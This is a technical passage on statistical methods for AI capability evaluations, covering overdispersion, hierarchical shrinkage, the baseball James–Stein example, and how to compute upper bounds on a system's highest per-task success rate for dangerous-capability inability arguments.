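Results that vary more than a binomial model predicts are *overdispersed*. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026) reported high overdispersion on two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics problems) and Toolathlon (tasks for agents that use software tools). Buran and Čadek started with a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Adding a beta distribution around the predicted rate, with a single concentration κ for all agents and tasks, markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks.

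Like φ in HiBayES, κ measures how much the actual rates differ from predictions that already account for each task's difficulty, and the two results agree. If a task's difficulty varies between systems, an older system's failures at it are limited evidence about a newer one.

The extra variation hardly affected the order of the agents, with rank correlations of at least 0.995, but it greatly increased the uncertainty, which standard methods substantially understated. For example, if κ is 2 and an agent attempts a task ten times, the variance of its number of successes is four times the binomial value, and the standard error is twice as large. Someone who only wants to know which agent is best can mostly ignore this, except in close comparisons. It directly affects an upper bound, because the bound is an estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty.

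Hardy and colleagues also studied rankings, but they used normal effects on the log-odds scale instead of a beta distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of their rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (an AI model with its scaffold) and between 0.15 and 0.84 for AI models alone. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.1, because the evaluations covered too few scaffolds.

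Their data contained few repeated attempts by the same system at the same task, so they could not separate a system's particular strength or weakness on one task from the luck of a single attempt. An evaluator with one attempt per task cannot learn r for the same reason. Large public leaderboards of this kind are therefore a poor source for a prior on how one system's success rate varies across tasks.

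### Independent and pooled estimates in a biology trial

The randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows the effect pooling can have with only a few tasks. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

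The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 participants with AI did, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to tell whether AI helped. Results on individual tasks leaned in favour of AI, with its users doing better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without.

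After seeing these results, the researchers fitted four Bayesian regressions. Two used the totals for each task, and two used individual participants' data and allowed for differences in their skill. In each pair, one model estimated every task's baseline and AI effect independently, and the other partially pooled them. All four used log-odds, and none was a beta-binomial.

The researchers chose between them by approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts each observation from all the others, without refitting it every time. The partially pooled model of individual participants scored best. It estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling had moved the estimate from below 1, where AI hinders, to above 1, where it helps, presumably because the other comparisons outweighed nine completions.

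The four models gave broadly similar estimates of the pooled effect of AI but different estimates for individual tasks. An evaluator interested in the average effect could therefore have used any of them, but the choice mattered for one concerned about the task where AI helps most. A cross-validation score that averages over all participants and tasks is not designed to guide that choice.

The trial produced something close to an upper bound. For a new task of the same kind, the selected model predicted a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers concluded that AI was unlikely to multiply the success rate on a "typical" task by more than 2.62. This figure bounds only the relative effect on a typical task. Five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, so any estimate for the most affected task would depend heavily on the prior.

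### Forecasts of success in repeated attempts

Some researchers use the beta-binomial model to predict *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The simplest way to forecast it is to put the average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this can be badly wrong when success rates vary between tasks. Suppose a system succeeds on 20% of attempts overall. If every task has a 20% success rate, ten attempts at each will solve 89% of the tasks. If the system instead always solves one task in five and never solves the others, ten attempts will solve only 20%.

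*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* tested such forecasts on questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers first predicted each question's success rate from its text, for ten configurations of AI models. Following Kazdan and colleagues, they then added a beta distribution around each prediction and corrected the average level of the predictions. They estimated the correction and the beta distribution's concentration from 1,400 questions and tested the forecasts on 1,387 others, with ten attempts per question.

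When responses were limited to 512 tokens, the simple formula predicted that ten attempts would solve 90.1% of questions. The beta-binomial forecast was 52.1%, and the observed figure was 51.4%. Because the researchers introduced the correction and the beta distribution together, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

The forecasts were less accurate where success was rare. With a limit of 128 tokens, 0.35% of questions were solved within ten attempts. The beta-binomial forecast was 1.43%, about four times the actual rate, and the simple formula's forecast was 9.8%. Overestimates would make a safety evaluator too cautious, but there is no reason to expect forecasts on other tasks to err in the same direction. The test also stopped at ten attempts, and the reported figures are averages over all questions and configurations, which can be accurate even if the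 forecast for the easiest question is poor.

### Averages, comparisons and effects

None of these studies set out to bound the highest task success rate, and none gives such a bound among its main findings. They estimate average success rates, compare AI systems, or measure the effect of something the researchers varied, such as reasoning effort or feedback format. Luettgau and colleagues discuss a safety threshold, but it applies to the average success rate rather than the highest task rate. They describe a developer that becomes concerned once a model answers more than 25% of a benchmark correctly, and they recommend comparing the whole posterior interval with that threshold.

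The difference in purpose also affects how many attempts seem enough. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so running ten instead of five made no significant difference. But for a single task on which every attempt fails, the exact upper limit on the success rate falls from 45% after five attempts to 26% after ten.

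## What shrinkage gains overall and loses on an exceptional task

Pooling improves an evaluator's estimates overall but makes them worse for some tasks. The standard illustration uses the baseball players who appeared earlier in the Stan tutorial. Their later results are known, so anyone can check which estimates improved.

### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the players' first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their batting averages for the rest of it. Most players had several hundred more attempts that season. Efron and Morris knew that Roberto Clemente was an exceptionally good hitter, and included him because they expected an extreme case to be unfavourable to their method.

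The method was the James–Stein estimator, an older relative of the hierarchical model for normally distributed data. Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that chance variation had a variance of about 1 for every player. They then estimated each player's value as

mean + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (player's value − mean),

where k is the number of players and V is the sum of their squared distances from the mean. If all 18 players had been equally good, V would have been about 17. It was 19, so chance could explain nearly all of the differences, and the formula moved every player 79% of the way to the mean. In a beta-binomial model, a shrinkage factor of 79% after 45 attempts corresponds to an r of about 170.

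Shrinkage cut total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on the transformed scale. On the ordinary scale, *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 4.18 thousandths for the raw averages and 1.20 thousandths for the shrunken ones, or typical errors of 6.5 and 3.5 percentage points. Complete pooling, which predicts the overall mean of 26.5% for everyone, had a mean squared error of 1.35 thousandths, so ignoring the individual records entirely would have achieved most of the gain.

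| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 40.0% | 29.0% | 34.6% |
| F. Robinson | 37.8% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| F. Howard | 35.6% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Johnstone | 33.3% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Munson | 17.8% | 24.4% | 31.6% |

Shrinkage improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions, but only narrowly, since his raw average was 5.4 points too high and his shrunken prediction was 5.6 points too low. Squared error penalizes these two errors almost equally, but they have very different consequences for an inability argument, where an overestimate makes the evaluator too cautious and an underestimate can hide a dangerous capability.

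*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) calls this the "Clemente problem". Good results overall can hide poor ones on unusual cases, and Clemente's estimate relied too much on less talented players. *Rejoinder* (Efron, 2010), a reply to commentators, asks readers to imagine that the same table shows cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Few people would then be happy to see the best drug's rate lowered from 40% to 29%. Dangerous-capability tests resemble the drug example because the evaluator is looking for the exceptional task.

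### Why the total can fall while one estimate gets worse

An observed success rate is right on average but noisy. Shrinkage reduces the noise and introduces a bias towards the population mean. If w is the shrinkage factor, the expected squared error for a task with true rate p is

(1 − w)² × p(1 − p)/n + w² × (p − μ)².

Without shrinkage, the expected squared error of a task's estimated success rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of attempts. With shrinkage, the error is the sum of the remaining noise, which is smaller for every task, and the squared bias, which is small for tasks near the mean and large for distant ones. If most tasks are near the mean, the total error across tasks falls.

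For a beta population with known μ and r, the expected squared error over the whole population falls to n/(r + n) of its original size. With Beta(1, 19) and ten attempts per task, that is one third, much the same gain as in the baseball data. But for a task with a true rate of 30%, the expected squared error *rises* by 43%, and the average estimate is only 13%. In this example, shrinkage makes the estimate worse for any task with a rate above 24%, which is about one task in 200. (It also does so for tasks below 0.9%, but those errors are small overestimates.)

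Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, explain the gain with two regression lines. For a given true value, the observations scatter evenly around it, so the best line for predicting observations from true values has a slope of one. An evaluator, however, must predict the true value from an observation. High observations include more lucky results than unlucky ones, so the best line for this prediction is flatter. Shrinkage estimators are designed to approximate the flatter line. They help a lot when the true values are close together but only a little when they are far apart.

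For four or more independent normal measurements with the same known variance, shrinking them towards their common mean with the James–Stein estimator lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example in which a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages, and shrinking all 19 numbers together still lowers the expected total error. So a lower total error is not evidence that the tasks have anything in common.

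The guarantee covers only the total error. Such results belong to compound decision theory, reviewed by Zhang (2003) in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, where the measure of a method is its average loss over all the problems in a set. By that measure, small improvements on nineteen tasks can outweigh a serious error on a twentieth. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for a single member of a group of k can reach about k/4 times its unshrunken value, and the maximum for their 18 players was 4.60 times.

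This worst case occurs for members far enough from the mean to have a large bias but not far enough to show that the group is diverse. A very distant value increases V, which weakens the shrinkage for every member, including the outlier.

### A cap on the movement

Efron and Morris had already proposed a remedy, the *limited-translation* rule, which shrinks every estimate but never moves one more than a fixed number of standard errors from its observed value. The shrunken prediction for Clemente had moved 1.56 standard errors. Capping the move at 0.68 standard errors raised the prediction from 29.0% to 35.1%, very close to the final 34.6%. In theory, this cap keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error and lowers the maximum expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times what it would be without shrinkage.

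A looser cap on shrinkage gave a prediction of 33.4% for Clemente. It cut total error by a factor of 3.91, compared with 3.50 for ordinary shrinkage, which has no cap, and 3.01 for the tighter cap. Pericchi and Perez get a similar effect by giving the population distribution heavier tails, which raises the prediction for Clemente to as much as 31.4%.

But the cap depends only on the observed record. Thurman Munson had the second-lowest average after 45 attempts and the second-highest for the rest of the season. Shrinkage moved his prediction in the right direction, from 17.8% to 24.4%. The looser cap limited it to 23.3% and the tighter one to 21.8%, so the rule that improved Clemente's prediction increased the largest error in the data set.

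For a task with 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points, and a cap of 0.68 standard errors would keep the estimate at 20% or higher. A cap doesn't help for a task with no successes, because there is no high observed rate to preserve.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In case B, one task had 3 successes in 10 attempts and the other nineteen had none, so the overall mean was 1.5%. If the evaluator holds μ at that value, the estimate for the first task is (0.015r + 3)/(r + 10):

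| r | Estimated rate | Posterior upper bound | Times less probable the results are than at the best-fitting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 51% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 31% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 6.3% | 12% | 16 |
| 200 | 2.9% | 5% | 53 |

At r = 200, even the upper bound is below 8.7%, the exact lower limit from that task's own ten attempts, so shrinkage has effectively outweighed those attempts.

The last column shows that the results are evidence against this. With μ still at 1.5%, the likelihood is highest when r is about 1.7, which gives an estimate of 26%. One task has three successes and the other nineteen have none, which suggests that success rates vary widely between tasks, so the maximum-likelihood fit hardly pools at all. An outlier that shows up in the data can therefore avoid most of the shrinkage if the evaluator lets the data determine r.

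The protection fails when someone imposes a large r, for example through a fixed prior, a narrow hyperprior, or a concentration borrowed from an earlier model that failed everything. The strong prior in Longjohn and colleagues' simulation was equivalent to about 4,000 imaginary answers per task. A prior that strong with a mean of 1.5% would give an estimate of 1.6% for the task with three successes.

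Even when the evaluator leaves r free, the data do not determine it precisely. The results are only 2.6 times less probable at r = 10 than at the best-fitting value, but the estimate is 16% at r = 10 and 26% at the best-fitting value. Averaging over r gives an estimate between these two, and with twenty tasks its exact value depends a good deal on the hyperprior.

### How much of a high score is luck

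A good reason to use shrinkage is that the best observed result in a group usually overstates the truth. The top scorer is probably both able and lucky, and the luck does not last. This is called the *winner's curse*. The four best baseball players averaged 36.7% over their first 45 attempts and 28.6% for the rest of the season. Their shrunken predictions averaged 28.4%, which was almost exactly right for the group, even though the prediction for Clemente, one of the four, was wrong.

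The same thing happens with tasks. If all twenty tasks had a true success rate of 1.5%, about three would show at least one success in ten attempts by luck, and there is a 95% chance that the highest observed rate would be 10% or more. So one success in ten attempts at the best of twenty tasks gives an evaluator little reason to think that task is exceptional.

In Case B, by contrast, if all the rates were 1.5%, the chance that any of the twenty tasks would show three or more successes would be only 0.7%. Luck may well have inflated the 30%, but it is a poor explanation for the whole difference between 30% and 1.5%.

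#### Selection and the prior

A common response to the winner's curse is to correct an estimate for having been selected as the highest. Bayesian analysis seems to need no such correction, because the posterior for a treatment appears to be the same whether or not someone selected it for its extreme result. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) discusses this puzzle, which the statistician Philip Dawid raised.

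With a flat fixed prior, for example, 3 successes in 10 attempts give an estimate of 33%, whether the evaluator tested one task or picked the best of a thousand. Many people find this hard to accept, and they are right to be suspicious if the flat prior describes the thousand tasks poorly. If the true rates did come from a flat distribution, tasks with 3 successes in 10 would have an average true success rate of 33%, and picking one of them afterwards would not change that.

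Senn recasts the problem as a hierarchical model, which offers another explanation of the paradox but also reveals what Senn calls a "disturbing dependence" on the prior. In a later post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) suggests that a hyperprior partly restores the intuition that selection matters. When μ and r are uncertain, 999 poor results on the other tasks change what the evaluator believes about the population, which corrects for selection by lowering the estimate for the best task.

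Efron illustrates this correction with a study that compared 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. The gene with the largest test statistic scored 5.29, and the estimate of its true effect was 4.11. If the population distribution behind that estimate were exactly right, the estimate would need no further adjustment for the gene having been selected as the largest of thousands. As Efron puts it, assuming a prior amounts to claiming an infinite number of relevant past cases. Efron had only the 6,033 genes from which to estimate the distribution, and left open how much of this immunity to selection remains when the distribution is estimated. An evaluator with twenty tasks has far less data, especially about the upper end of the distribution.

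The defence therefore justifies some shrinkage of a high observed rate. The right amount depends on the population of tasks, which a small sample describes badly when one task is a genuine exception.

### A solvable task with no successes

A task with a 20% success rate yields no successes in ten attempts with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%. If the test includes five such tasks, the chance that at least one of them shows no successes is 43%. The hierarchical model treats tasks as exchangeable, so that task gets the same posterior as an impossible task with no successes in ten attempts.

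With the population Beta(1, 19), ten failures give an estimate of 3.3%. This is closer to the true rate of 20% than the observed rate of zero is, so by the usual measure shrinkage has improved the estimate, as it did for Munson. But it has also lowered the upper bound too far. The exact upper limit of 25.9% is above the true rate, while the pooled bound of 9.8% is less than half of it.

In case B, the fit that shrinks the visible outlier least also gives especially low bounds for the nineteen tasks with no successes. With r = 1.7 and a mean of 1.5%, the posterior upper bound for each of the nineteen is below 1%, and the probability that any particular one has a success rate above 20% is less than 0.1%. At r = 50, which shrinks the task with three successes so heavily that it barely stands out, the bound for the other nineteen is about 4%. As in the code-editing example, a small r puts a task's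 estimated success rate close to zero after a short run of failures.

This reasoning is sound if the population distribution is right. Most tasks that fail ten times may indeed be impossible, and the posterior describes that whole class correctly. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) distinguishes a group's average ability from one member's ability, using the example of students who each answer 20 test questions. The posterior mean for a student with a given score is the average ability of *all* students with that score. Testing enough students can make the estimate of this average as precise as desired, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about one student's ability below a certain point unless that student answers more questions.

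Similarly, adding more tasks to an evaluation shows more precisely how often tasks the model fails ten times are solvable, but not which ones are. More attempts at the same tasks do help identify them. For a task with a 20% success rate, a second round of ten attempts would lower the chance of seeing no successes from 10.7% to 1.2%. This would take 190 more attempts for the nineteen tasks in case B.

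### Average and per-task coverage

A 95% bound can have two kinds of coverage. *Per-task coverage*, which the exact upper limit has, means that the bound holds at least 95% of the time for each task, whatever its true rate. *Average coverage* means that the bounds hold 95% of the time when averaged over tasks, so high coverage for some tasks can make up for low coverage for others.

A posterior upper bound from a hierarchical model achieves its stated coverage only on average across tasks, and only if the population distribution is right. For example, if the bounds always hold for nineteen of twenty tasks and never for the twentieth, their average coverage is exactly 95%, even though the twentieth could be the task with the highest success rate in every test.

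The following table gives the per-task coverage of three upper bounds after ten attempts. Two are posterior bounds with the population distribution fixed in advance, one at Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%, and the other at Beta(0.5, 49.5), which has a mean of 1%.

| True task rate | Pooled bound, Beta(1, 19) | Pooled bound, Beta(0.5, 49.5) | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
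| 5% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 100% |
| 20% | 62% | Under 0.1% | 100% |
| 30% | 15% | 0% | 97% |

The zero in the last row holds for any possible result. Even if the system succeeds in all ten attempts, the posterior is Beta(10.5, 49.5), with a mean of 17.5%. The evaluator would then report a 95% probability that the success rate is below the upper bound of 26%.

The arithmetic is correct. Under Beta(0.5, 49.5), only about three tasks in a billion have success rates above 30%, so ten successes are more likely to reflect extraordinary luck on a task much harder than the result suggests. If task rates really came from that distribution, the bound would hold for 95% of tasks, but an evaluator looking for an exception is worried that the rates did not come from it.

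Hoff shows the same pattern for normal data. For groups near the mean, 95% posterior intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time, but coverage approaches zero as a group's true value moves away from the mean. If the population and the measurements have equal variances, coverage is about 99% at the mean and 41% at three standard deviations from it. Hoff notes that the outlying groups are often the ones of most concern, such as low-ability students or counties with high radon levels.

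### Robust intervals for the average

Even average coverage can fall below the nominal level if the population has an unexpected shape. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) calculates how large the loss can be for ordinary intervals, which assume a normal population. If the assumed variance is right but the shape is wrong, the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be as low as 74%. The potential loss grows with the amount of shrinkage. As a rule of thumb, it is under five percentage points if the shrinkage factor is 0.7 or less. For ten attempts per task, this corresponds to an r of up to about 23, although a result for normal data applies only roughly to small counts.

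Their robust intervals are centred on the same shrunken estimates but are wider, to allow for the bias that shrinkage introduces. The width is based on the worst population compatible with certain features of the data, such as the variance of the true values. In simulations with 100 groups and normal errors, average coverage fell as low as 79% for the ordinary intervals but stayed above 91% for the robust ones. For estimates of the effects of American neighbourhoods on children's later incomes, the robust intervals were on average only 12–25% as long as unshrunken ones.

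These intervals guarantee average coverage across a large number of groups, whatever the shape of the population, but not coverage for each group. Armstrong and colleagues state that shrinkage can shorten intervals substantially only if coverage is low for some groups. These are the groups far from their predicted values, and the data do not directly show which ones they are. An evaluator who reports average capability over a hundred tasks might reasonably accept this, but average coverage is of little use to one who needs a bound for the task the system does best.

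### Intervals that hold for every group

A confidence interval for one group can use data from other groups and still keep its coverage guarantee for each group. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, start from the fact that a 95% interval can miss the true value by being too high or too low. The standard interval misses 2.5% of the time in each direction. An uneven split is also valid, and it can differ between possible true values, as long as the two parts always add up to 5%.

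Yu and Hoff choose the split that makes the interval as short as possible for the values that are likely given the other groups' data. They base the split only on the other groups, so it is independent of the group's own data and the 95% coverage holds exactly. If the other groups are misleading, the interval may be wider than necessary, but its coverage is unaffected. By contrast, a hierarchical posterior interval stays narrow for an unusual group, and its coverage falls.

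Yu and Hoff tested the method on radon measurements from homes in Minnesota. For the 82 counties with at least two homes in the sample, the standard intervals were 30% wider on average than the new ones, which were narrower in 77 counties. The gains were largest for counties with few homes and average radon levels close to the overall mean. They then simulated 10,000 data sets, treating the observed county means and variances as the true values. Ordinary posterior intervals were about as narrow as the new ones, but their coverage ranged from 91% to 98% across counties. The new intervals have 95% coverage in every county if measurements within each county are normally distributed.

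Counts of successes in ten attempts are not normally distributed, so the method does not apply to them as it stands. A more basic problem is that the method narrows the interval by moving error from one end to the other, which an evaluator cannot do with an upper bound alone.

Suppose an evaluator used the results on nineteen tasks to justify an upper limit of 15% on the success rate for a twentieth task whenever the model failed all ten attempts at it. If the true rate were 20%, the model would fail all ten attempts in 10.7% of tests, and the limit would be wrong each time. Its coverage for that task could be no higher than 89.3%. The same argument rules out any other fixed limit below 25.9%, because some rate above the limit would produce ten straight failures more than 5% of the time. To report a limit below 25.9% after ten failures, the evaluator has to give up the 95% guarantee for each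 task and rely on an assumption about the population of tasks.

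## Upper bounds on the highest task rate

To rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the system's highest success rate on any task. A single fitted model yields several numbers that a reader could mistake for this bound. In case A, where the system fails all ten attempts at each of twenty tasks, four such numbers range from 5% to 48.5%.

### Four numbers from one model

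Suppose the evaluator fixes the population distribution at Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. Ten failures at a task turn this into Beta(1, 19), so after case A all twenty tasks have the same posterior.

| Quantity | Meaning | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest posterior mean | The highest of the twenty single-task estimates | 5% |
| Upper bound for one named task | With 95% probability, the rate on this task is lower | 14.6% |
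| Upper bound on the highest tested rate | With 95% probability, all twenty tested tasks have lower rates | 27.0% |
| Upper bound on the highest untested rate | With 95% probability, all of M new tasks have lower rates (here M = 20) | 48.5% |

The choice matters in practice. With ten attempts at a task, an attacker has a 40% chance of at least one success if the task rate is 5%, and a 96% chance if it is 27%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies bounds on this sort of probability for AI agents with a limited number of tries at a multi-step task, and suggests that these bounds could inform deployment decisions.

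The four values are easy to check by hand. The mean of Beta(1, 19) is 1/20, or 5%. The probability that a rate from Beta(1, c) is at most x is 1 − (1 − x)^c, so the bound for one named task solves

1 − (1 − x)^19 = 0.95, which gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/19) = 14.6%.

For the highest tested rate, all twenty rates have to be at most x at once:

[1 − (1 − x)^19]^20 = 0.95.

The twentieth root of 0.95 is 0.99744, so (1 − x)^19 = 0.00256 and x = 27.0%. Each task can have at most a 0.26% probability, or one in 390, of exceeding the bound, because any of the twenty tasks could exceed it.

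The untested tasks have no recorded failures, so their success rates still follow Beta(1, 9). Replacing the exponent 19 with 9 gives an upper bound of 48.5% on the highest of these rates. The upper bound for a single untested task is 28.3%, slightly higher than the bound on the highest of the twenty tested rates.

The task with the best score may not have the highest true rate, so a bound on that task's rate is different from a bound on the highest rate. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (Malinovsky and Rinott, 2009) distinguishes the true value for the group that scored highest from the highest true value in any group. Dawid's selection paradox concerned the former. In case B, under the same fixed Beta(1, 9), the only task with successes has 3, and it has only about a 60% chance of having the highest rate. The two bounds are still almost equal, at 35.9%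 for that task and 36.3% for the highest of the twenty, because nearly all the very high values come from that task. In case A no task stands out, and the bounds differ by a factor of almost two.

### Formulas and a sampling recipe

In a full hierarchical model, μ and r are uncertain too. Tak and Morris give each task's posterior for known μ and r, and given those two parameters the task rates are independent. Let F_j(x) be the probability, under task j's posterior Beta(rμ + y_j, r(1 − μ) + n_j − y_j), of a rate of at most x. For J tested tasks,

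P(highest tested rate ≤ x | data) = E[F_1(x) × F_2(x) × … × F_J(x) | data].

The expectation E averages over the posterior distribution of μ and r. The upper bound is the x for which the result equals 95%.

For untested tasks, F(x) is the probability of a rate of at most x under the population distribution itself, Beta(rμ, r(1 − μ)), and

P(highest of M untested rates ≤ x | data) = E[F(x)^M | data].

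This is a *posterior predictive* calculation, because it makes predictions about tasks that the evaluator has not observed. It assumes that the new tasks come from the same population as the tested ones. Both formulas also work with other distributions in place of the beta. For example, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits mixtures of beta distributions to AI success rates, and an evaluator could use such a mixture for F.

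In both formulas, an evaluator has to multiply the probabilities for a given μ and r before averaging over μ and r. Averaging the bounds computed for each μ and r is also wrong. For example, if after case A the posterior were split evenly between Beta(1, 9) and Beta(1, 99), the bounds on the highest tested rate would be 27.0% and 5.3%. Their average is about 16%, but the correct bound is 24%, because the population with higher rates still has half the probability.

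Simulation avoids the algebra:

1. Draw one pair (μ, r) from its posterior distribution.
2. Using this pair, draw a rate for every tested task from that task's beta posterior. For a bound on untested tasks, draw M rates from Beta(rμ, r(1 − μ)) instead.
3. Record the largest of these rates and discard the rest.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and report the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.

To bound the highest task rate, the maximum across tasks is taken in each posterior draw, and the bound is the 95th percentile of those maxima. Computing the 95th percentile for each task and reporting the largest gives 14.6% in case A, which is only the bound for a single named task.

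The Stan tutorial applies this recipe to the 18 baseball players, although it computes a probability instead of a bound. In each posterior draw, the program checks whether the largest of the 18 true success rates is above 35%:

| Model | Chance that some player's true rate is above 35% |
|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0% |
| No pooling | 99% |
| Partial pooling, beta | 60% |
| Partial pooling, normal log-odds | 25% |

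Under the beta model, the highest true rate is more likely than not to exceed 35%, even though the largest posterior mean is only 32%. The two partially pooled models' estimates of the best player's ability also differ more than their largest posterior means, 32% and 29%, suggest.

Before simulation was as convenient as it is now, Fong (1992), in *A bayesian approach to the estimation of the largest normal mean*, used a hierarchical model for normal data. Fong computed the posterior mean and variance of the largest mean by numerical integration over at most three dimensions.

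### Why posterior means understate the maximum

The largest posterior mean among the tasks is never greater than the posterior mean of the highest rate. In every posterior draw, each task's rate is at most the highest rate in that draw. Averaging over all draws preserves the inequality, so every task's posterior mean, including the largest, is at most the posterior mean of the highest rate. In case A, under Beta(1, 9), the largest posterior mean is 5% and the posterior mean of the highest rate is 17%. The 5% figure is therefore too low even as a best estimate of the highest rate, let alone as an upper bound.

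Malinovsky and Rinott derive the same result from Jensen's inequality, and point out that the largest *unshrunken* estimate is instead too high on average over repeated tests. Both errors grow with the number of groups. Wright, Stern and Cressie (2003), in *Loss functions for estimation of extrema with an application to disease mapping*, had the same problem with maps of disease risk, which officials use to look for "hotspots" that may need intervention. Taking the maximum of the posterior means gave biased estimates.

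#### Too little spread

The problem is not confined to the top task. A whole set of posterior means is too narrow. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) presents this as the Ghosh–Louis theorem, which Louis proved in 1984 for normal models and Ghosh extended to other distributions in 1992. For J task rates p_1, …, p_J with average p̄, and posterior means m_1, …, m_J with average m̄,

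E[(1/J) × Σ(p_j − p̄)² | data] ≥ (1/J) × Σ(m_j − m̄)².

The left side is how much the true rates are expected to vary under the posterior, and the right side is how much their posterior means vary. The two are equal only if the data leave no doubt about how far each rate is from the average.

In Case A, an extreme example, all twenty posterior means are 5%, so their spread is zero. But Beta(1, 19) has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, and the expected variance of the twenty true rates corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A bar chart of the posterior means would show twenty identical bars, even though the model implies that some tasks have true rates several times as high as others.

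Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, explain this by the purpose of the estimates. Posterior means are best for minimizing total squared error, but they can misrepresent the distribution of the true values or rank them poorly. No single set of estimates is best for all three purposes. Shen and Louis propose a compromise, which *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) applies to the effects of a programme at different sites. The method pools the posterior draws for all the sites, takes as many evenly spaced percentiles as there are sites, and assigns these values to the sites in order of their expected ranks.

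With twenty tasks, the percentiles are the 2.5th, the 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th. In case A the top estimate would be 17.6%, close to the 17% mean of the highest rate and far above 5%. But all the tasks have the same expected rank, so the evaluator has no reason to assign that estimate to any particular task.

Malinovsky and Rinott suggest a simpler remedy for the ordered values, from lowest to highest. Ordinary shrinkage gives a weight of w to the observed values and 1 − w to their mean. When there are more than about 25 groups, they recommend replacing w with √w. The baseball data have slightly fewer groups, but they illustrate the size of the change. The weight on the observed averages rises from 21% to 46% (√0.21 ≈ 0.46), and the estimate of the best true average rises from 29% to about 33%. The rule doesn't help in case A, where the observed rates and their mean are all zero.

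These methods improve estimates of the highest rate, but none of them gives an upper bound that holds with 95% probability. They also rely more on the model. *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* warns that triple-goal estimates depend on the entire population distribution, so a wrong choice of distribution affects them more than it affects posterior means. An upper bound on the highest rate has the same weakness because it depends on the distribution's upper tail.

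### Case A with three populations

The bounds depend heavily on the population the evaluator assumes. The table repeats the calculation for case A with two others, Beta(1, 1), which is flat, and Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%:

| Fixed population | Largest posterior mean | Bound for one named task | Bound on highest of 20 tested | Bound on highest of 20 untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 23.8% | 41.9% | 99.7% |
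| Beta(1, 9) | 5.0% | 14.6% | 27.0% | 48.5% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 5.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, the bound on the highest rate among tested tasks falls by a factor of eight and the bound for untested tasks falls by a factor of seventeen, although every row uses the same 200 failures.

The bounds for untested tasks in the last column would be the same if the evaluator had run no attempts. With a fixed population, results on one task carry no information about another, so these bounds come entirely from the prior. The attempts can affect them only if the model learns μ and r from the data. In case A the effect would be large, because 200 straight failures have a probability of 15% under Beta(1, 99) but about three in ten million under Beta(1, 9). How low the fitted rates go would still depend on the hyperprior.

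The gap between the last two columns shows how much the ten attempts at each tested task contribute. The gap is very large under the flat population. Under Beta(1, 99), the bounds for tested and untested tasks are nearly the same, because that population acts like 100 imaginary attempts per task and ten more add little.

The bound also rises with the number of untested tasks, M. Under Beta(1, 9), it is 28.3% for one task, 48.5% for twenty and 66.6% for a thousand. A claim about "other tasks of this kind" is therefore incomplete without a value of M.

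### A limit without pooling

The evaluator can check a pooled bound on the tested tasks by computing each task's exact upper limit from its own attempts and comparing the bound with the largest limit. This limit does not require a population distribution. It is 25.9% in case A, where every task has the same limit, and 60.7% in case B, where it comes from the task with 3 successes.

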